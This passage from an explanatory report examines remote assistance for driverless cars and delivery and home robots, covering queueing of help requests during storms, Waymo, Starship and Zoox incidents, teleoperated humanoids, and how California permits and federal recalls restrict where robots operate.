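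A large pool of agents copes well with requests that arrive independently. Suppose 3,000 cars each send one request an hour, and an agent takes an average of 30 seconds to answer. This keeps 25 agents busy on average. If the company has 30 on duty, the same kind of queueing model as in the previous section predicts that a quarter of requests will wait, but the average wait over all requests will be only 1.5 seconds. This is much better than one operator with eleven robots, because any free agent can help any car.

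Suppose a storm then doubles the number of questions to about 100 a minute, of which the 30 agents can answer only 60. After ten minutes, more than 300 cars are waiting, and a car that sends a new question will wait more than five minutes for an answer. The company had a fifth more agents than it needed on an ordinary day, but far too few for the storm.

Waymo's freeway events suggest that its cars' difficulties come in clusters. Five of the Phoenix events happened on one day, and so did all seven in the Bay Area. The cars run much the same software, so a set of cones that misleads one will probably mislead the next. If all seven cars in the Bay Area had requested help instead of driving in, a pool of 30 agents could easily have handled the requests. But a flood or power cut that left every car in a city needing help could easily overwhelm the agents. Making the cars more cautious would then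 lengthen the queue, because each car would send more requests when the agents were busiest.

Several companies told Markey's office that a car that can't get an answer in time is often designed to reach a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling off to the side of the road. This is a good fallback for one car on a wide street, but 300 cars could block the streets that fire engines need, and a car in a closed freeway lane may have no safe place to pull over. Markey's office also points out that the car has to do this manoeuvre without the help it asked for. Waymo's crash data include collisions with its stopped cars, but not the time other people lose behind them.

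### Delivery robots and home robots

According to Starship, its delivery robot that crossed on red in Tallinn failed to recognise its situation, like the Zoox vehicle in the smoke, so nothing prompted it to call an operator. A bus hit the robot, and passengers on the bus were hurt, which shows that a robot's small size and low speed don't limit the harm it can cause in traffic.

Starship kept its robots away from that junction, which is a much narrower restriction than a ban on all freeways. This is enough if the cause was unique to that junction, but other junctions could easily have similarly confusing lights and signals. One accident is also very weak evidence of how reliable the robots normally are. A fair comparison with human couriers would need the distance each group travels on the same streets and every injury it contributes to.

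Humanoid robots for the home may need a different kind of remote help. Waymo's agents answer questions for a car that can drive itself. In the trials by Nguyen and colleagues, no policy completed any of the five tasks on a walking humanoid, so anyone who offered such a robot for those tasks would need a person to control its movements remotely. The robot would never work alone, so by the formula in the previous section its fan-out would be 0 + 1 = 1, meaning that each working robot would need its own operator. Delay would matter more than it does for Waymo because the operator would be moving the robot's arms, not just answering questions. The operator would also be able to see into someone's home throughout the job.

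A householder who watched this robot fold towels might credit it with the operator's skill. To know what the robot itself can do, the householder would need to be told which movements it made without the operator. Similarly, a taxi passenger whose car pauses at a junction and then moves off would need to be told whether the software or someone in Michigan resolved the problem.

### How regulators restrict where robots operate

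California controls driverless cars through permits. Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the November order added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit for public service. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction also covers the company's permit for driverless testing. Waymo therefore can't use driverless cars on the state's freeways to show that it has solved the problem. It would have to use simulation, closed courses or other means, such as cars with a person at the wheel if its permits allow them.

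The DMV's order removes all freeways from the cars' operating domain, although the trouble was with closures and police traffic breaks. This is crude but easy to enforce, because anyone with a map can tell whether a car is on a freeway. A rule against entering closed lanes would depend on the cars recognising closures, which they sometimes failed to do, and workers can close a lane in minutes. The order also prevents all the freeway trips that the cars would have completed safely. Some of those passengers will travel with human drivers instead, and no published comparison shows whether that is safer on freeways.

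Companies restrict themselves in the same way while they work on a repair. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) concerns 3,791 Waymo vehicles, and the interim remedy was to narrow where and in what weather they could operate. This works for floods that a forecast can predict, even if the cars themselves handle flooded roads poorly, but not for a burst water main on a dry day.

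These restrictions limit where a company's robots may work, but don't require the robots to detect when they have reached the edge of what they can do. Federal recalls come closer, because they treat poor recognition as a safety defect. Waymo's June report gives "failing to recognize the construction zone" as part of the defect, and Zoox recalled its fleet because the software might not detect smoke. A company that learns of such a failure may therefore have to repair it, but this happens one condition at a time, after the robot has already failed. A recall for smoke doesn't make the company show in advance that its cars can recognise dust or other unfamiliar conditions. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance, so each company decides who may answer a car's requests and how quickly.

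A recall also doesn't guarantee that the repair works. Waymo changed its software after the school bus incidents of 2025, but Claims Journal reports that most of the known violations came after the company said the update was in place. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 of the cars to find out whether the update had failed.
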